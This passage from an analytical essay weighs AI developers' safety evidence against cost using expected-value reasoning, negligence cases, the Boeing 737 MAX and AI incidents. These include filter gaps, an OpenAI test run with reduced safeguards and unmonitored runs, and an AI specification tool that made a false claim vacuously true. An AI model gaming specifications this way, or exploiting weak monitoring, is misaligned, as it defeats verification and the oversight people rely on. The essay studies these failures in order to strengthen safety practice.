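No person could read 180 million lines, but a small, trusted program can check every step. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If the model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years overstates how much the effort has fallen, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. Most of Claude's proofs show only that certain test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A library with such a proof could still return wrong answers. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that does one thing at a time. Claude did prove that one compression program in the Linux kernel follows its published specification,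 which is closer to what the seL4 team achieved.

Cheaper proofs still change which software is worth verifying. Suppose a person-year costs $200,000, so a 20-person-year proof costs $4 million. With s at one half and no false alarms, the proof is worth buying only if p × L exceeds $8 million. If AI cuts the cost to $40,000, p × L needs to exceed only $80,000, and thousands of ordinary libraries might be worth verifying.

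The break-even point moves less if people still have to check the specification. If that takes half a person-year, the total cost is $140,000 and p × L has to exceed $280,000. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor works. Those 26,000 lines are only 0.4 per cent of the length of the proof, but checking them still means reading about three times as many lines as the whole seL4 kernel contains.

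Leaving the specification to AI as well is risky. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became true only because its conditions could never be met. In another set of tests, leading models wrote specifications that had almost perfect syntax but matched the real code only about 46 per cent of the time. Anthropic's project avoided much of this danger by turning existing human-written tests into specifications, though this also limited what it could prove.

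Even a proof that takes little effort can take time from more useful work. astrangeattractor's blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* favours investing in verification but also recommends exploring measures that work for larger codebases and reliably deliver results sooner. A hospital running ten-year-old software would probably gain more from installing the latest updates than from a proof about one library.

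### When p and L are guesses

The rule is weakest for the most dangerous systems, because p and L are hardest to estimate for them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a warehouse fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and experts' estimates of p range from one in ten million to one in 100. A study with s at one half would be worth between $50,000 and $5 billion. If it costs $2 million, the developer could justify either buying it or skipping it by choosing which expert's estimate to use.

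Averaging the estimates is better than choosing one. If the developer is 99 per cent sure that p is one in ten million, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in 100, the average is about one in 10,000 and the study is worth about $50 million. Nearly all of that value comes from the small chance that the developer's preferred estimate is badly wrong. Uncertainty about a severe harm is therefore usually a reason to buy evidence. As Feakins and colleagues observed of existential catastrophe, the method fails if L is infinite, because any p above zero would then justify any expense.

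The developer can also use the rule to calculate how small p would have to be for the study to be a waste. Ignoring false alarms, the break-even value is cost ÷ (s × L), or one in 250,000 for the $1 trillion catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, showing that p is lower than that would take about 750,000 realistic trials without a catastrophe, which nobody can run. For the delivery scheduler, the break-even value is one in 250. An engineer could probably show that p is lower than that by checking what the scheduler has access to, without deciding whether p is one in a million or one in 10,000.

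Some decisions don't depend on p or L. If one study has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a problem and costs $2 million, and another has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the same problem and costs $300,000, the cheaper study gives four times the chance of revealing it per dollar, whatever the risk. A study that covers the wrong property or can't affect any decision is a waste at any finite level of risk. Developers can safely cut such waste even when they know very little about the danger.

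The claim that a hazard is negligible depends entirely on p and L, and the company that estimates them usually also pays for the study. Much of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose p for the hacking agent were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The $2 million study would save society an expected $5 million, but a company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected saving would be only $250,000 and it would skip the study. Some safety laws counter this incentive by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Whatever the law requires, an outside reviewer should check the estimate of p and count everyone's losses before a company skips a study because the hazard is small.

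## When weak evidence is negligent

In law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A developer can be careless in gathering evidence as well as in building its product, and if it skips a study to save money, it may later have to pay for the harm the study would have prevented. Two well-known tests for negligence and safety duties come from court cases about a sunken barge and a collapsed mine.

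### Two tests for a missing precaution

In January 1944, workers readjusted the ropes that held six barges to a pier in New York harbour. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the accident without a good excuse.

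A federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the test in algebra. An owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. Hand pointed out that the risk depends on time and place, since a barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. This harbour was busy with wartime traffic, so he held that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

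Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the fairest comparison is between B and the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. The rule for deciding whether to gather evidence has the same form, with an extra term for the chance that the evidence reveals the problem.

British law on workplace safety is stricter. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road unless they could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). A miner named Edwards died when one of these roads collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up the road would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, but Edwards's widow won. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that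 an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

Regulators allow for a larger disproportion between cost and benefit when the hazard is greater. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British nuclear inspectors suggested that a precaution could reasonably cost up to twice its benefit for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high ones. Suppose a $2 million test of an AI model would prevent an expected loss of $500,000. The developer can skip the test under the Hand formula, and even with a factor of two. With a factor of ten, it should be willing to spend up to $5 million, so it has to run the test.

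The British test also puts the burden of proof on the owner, in this case the developer. Suppose estimates of the benefit range from $100,000 to $10 million, and nobody can say which is right. An injured person relying on the Hand formula has to persuade a court that the benefit exceeded the $2 million cost, so the uncertainty helps the developer. Under the British test, the same uncertainty hurts the developer, because it has to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

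The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, still quotes the 1949 Edwards test in its *ALARP "at a glance"*. But SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a trade magazine article, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the main modern safety law, passed in 1974. Nobody wrote these laws with AI models in mind, either. The test is more useful here for showing how the required precautions could rise with the hazard than for predicting what a court would decide.

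### Following the rest of the industry

A developer might defend weak evidence by showing that its competitors had nothing better. Hand (1932) considered a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Two days earlier, government radio broadcasts had forecast strong winds, and four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*. The two tugs that kept going had no working radio receivers, which tug companies did not generally supply.

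Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". For some precautions, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* shows that courts were still quoting these lines decades later.

AI developers may be in a similar position. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They measure written commitments,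 and a company may do more than it promises. Still, a developer could match the median framework and leave out most of what older high-risk industries expect.

Industry custom matters more when a developer falls below it. According to the legal site Lawfare, breaking a safety law meant to prevent the harm that occurred is often powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and courts also consider industry standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* reports that US courts already use a voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, to help define reasonable care.

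A company's published framework could be evidence in a negligence case. *Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) finds that courts treat standards as evidence of what is reasonable but still decide for themselves. Standards can also help to show that a precaution was feasible and what people knew at the time. By the same reasoning, a framework that promised a test the company never ran could help to show that the test was possible and that the company understood the danger. A lawyers' analysis, Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up*, warns that claimants may even present a company's aspirational statements as a duty it imposed on itself.

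Anthropic's policy recommends stricter safeguards for the industry than the company promises to adopt alone. A claimant could cite the recommendation as proof that Anthropic knew its own safeguards were too weak. Anthropic could reply that it was describing safeguards that would be reasonable if the whole industry adopted them, and that it had said so openly.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of negligence law and AI, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects that following or exceeding best practice would give developers some protection. California's lawmakers wrote in their findings for SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

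But Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage testing. A developer that investigates a risk can show the court that it was diligent, but it also gives claimants evidence that it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Drug and car makers have the same incentive, but regulators make them test anyway. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that lawsuits can't replace rules that require developers to look for risks before anyone is harmed.

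### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to pitch its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the plane's angle to the oncoming air was too steep.

At first, MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, on the day that managers approved the change, a senior Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots'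 manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond quickly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how Boeing tested this assumption. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A real fault would also have shaken the captain's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose instead of the several that the accident crews faced at once.

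Boeing reconsidered the hazard after the redesign. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and the hazard classification stayed the same. But *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the safety and hazard assessments had not been consistently updated as MCAS changed, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), in the Anchorage Daily News, reports that Indonesia's investigators found the higher limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

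The official accounts differ on what Boeing simulated. The NTSB describes tests up to the maximum movement MCAS could command. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations, because the "major" classification did not require those tests. If so, the reasoning was circular, since the classification excused Boeing from the tests most likely to show that the classification was too low.

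The classification also let MCAS rely on a single sensor. Each plane had two, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the usual principle that no single fault should cause a catastrophe would have ruled out this design. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

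Boeing's staff had noticed several of the weaknesses. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. The following June, another employee answered a similar question by writing, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty.

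On 29 October 2018, the two sensors on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees apart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

Boeing had a defence on several points. It told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the redesign many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, and its experts had considered repeated activations and judged that crews could manage them. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots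 and a component supplier. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the regulator, but no "noncompliances".

That last finding would not have satisfied Hand, because a company can follow every rule and still omit a cheap precaution. Both sensors were already on the plane, but using them would have cost more than the software alone. In 2013, Boeing employees had worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. A fair calculation would include those costs and weigh them against the possible loss of a full airliner. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors, according to an FAA conclusion quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee.

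Evidence for an earlier version supports a new version only if the differences don't matter, and that claim needs its own evidence. Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 may have been a small edit to a program, but it allowed more than four times as much movement, at speeds where the function had not previously operated. The joint review recommended matching the amount of reassessment to a change's effect on the whole aircraft. For an AI agent, a single new permission could likewise matter more than months of further training.

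### When weak evidence is hard to defend

The legal tests and the Boeing case suggest five conditions that make it hard to defend relying on weak evidence:

- The harm would be severe or irreversible. This makes L large, and a British regulator would also accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit.
- The developer knows of a gap in the evidence, or would find it with a simple check. Boeing's engineer had asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash.
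- A better test or safeguard is cheap. When B is small, even a low probability of harm is enough to justify it.
- The system or its use has changed, but the developer still relies on the old safety case.
- The developer expresses more confidence than the data support. Other people may then drop their own precautions, as the FAA official did in agreeing to the shorter manual.

Weak evidence can be acceptable when little depends on it, even if everyone knows about the gap. For example, nobody may have tested an app's colour scheme on older phones. It is much worse when a company knows that it has not run a cheap test for a deadly fault.

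A developer can also have weak evidence without relying on it. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, it tightened the controls without waiting for confirmation. Treating the weak evidence as proof that the model was safe would have been much harder to defend.

### The AI episodes

Applying these conditions to AI companies does not show that any of them broke the law. A claimant would have to show that they were injured and that better evidence would probably have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan notes that courts sometimes relax the second requirement when the negligence is clear and the cause is hard to prove.

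The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters meets at least three of the conditions. The possible harm was enormous, comparing two message counts would have revealed the gap, and Anthropic rated the risk as very low while the gap was open. In its favour, the company seems not to have known about the gap at the time, and it later disclosed the problem and searched for misuse. That is importantly different from ignoring a warning. But not knowing is only a partial defence when a check is easy and the harm could be catastrophic.

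OpenAI had been warned about its security before the July 2026 incident, and it didn't monitor some of its training and other runs. It had good evidence about the safeguards in its products, but that evidence didn't apply to a test it ran with reduced safeguards. Cutting the internet connection would have been a fairly easy precaution for many tests. OpenAI could answer that developers must sometimes turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, that it had monitored the runs it thought riskiest, and that any large company receives many warnings, most of which look less important in hindsight. It also paused work after the incident. These are good reasons to run such tests and prioritize among them, but they don't explain why a test without the usual safeguards needed a route to outside systems.

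The 16-person survey in Anthropic's February report is a milder case. The company drew a stronger conclusion than the answers could support, and offering finer answer choices would have taken almost no effort. But the conclusion appears to have been right, and Anthropic published enough for METR to find the weakness. No one is known to have been hurt, so a court would have nothing to compensate. The survey would be much harder to defend if a company used it to justify releasing a model that might really be able to automate research.

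The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan, the estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week so it could launch a day before Google's competing model. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. Even if the court accepts the allegation, it will have to consider whether the longer evaluation would have prevented the death. The court may have to decide whether the tests were good enough if it accepts OpenAI's account instead.

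### Races and deep uncertainty

The objections to demanding a high-assurance case apply here too. If no affordable evidence could show that a frontier model is safe, a duty to have adequate evidence amounts to a duty to stop, and less careful rivals may overtake any company that stops.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. He therefore wants developers to pay for harm from such failures whether or not they were careless. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in what was then Britain's highest court, who said in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at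 all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Like OpenAI, developers say that they took reasonable precautions.

A company that counts only its own losses may also call a precaution unaffordable when it isn't. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a company with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety programmes. They cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and leave a 1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent risk, respectively, of a $200 billion catastrophe. Moving from the second to the third costs $150 million and saves society an expected $800 million, so the Hand formula requires it. The company could afford the move, but it would protect only an expected $20 million of the company's own assets.

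A race can legitimately change the calculation. Suppose a three-month delay costs $1 billion and removes a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected benefit of $5 billion. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a competitor's model would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the expected benefit falls to $500 million, and the Hand formula no longer requires the delay. Under the British test with a factor of ten, the company would still have to wait.

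The same argument is a much weaker excuse for skipping cheap checks. A $2 million test that removes a one in 10,000 chance of the catastrophe is worth $100 million, or $10 million after the same 90 per cent discount. The discount also makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. An attacker whom one company turns away may use a competitor's model, but a company that stops its own agent from breaking into a hospital prevents that harm even if its competitors are careless.

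Deep uncertainty is a better defence when experts disagree about methods. Another Lawfare article observes that "reasonable care" works less well as a standard when opinions are sharply divided, and that decades of effort have failed to define reasonable software development. A court should hesitate to blame a developer for choosing one respected way of testing for hidden misalignment over another. But this disagreement doesn't justify stating a confident conclusion, and it has little bearing on simpler failures. A developer can check whether its filter is running, or reread its safety case after giving the model a new password, without a settled theory of alignment.
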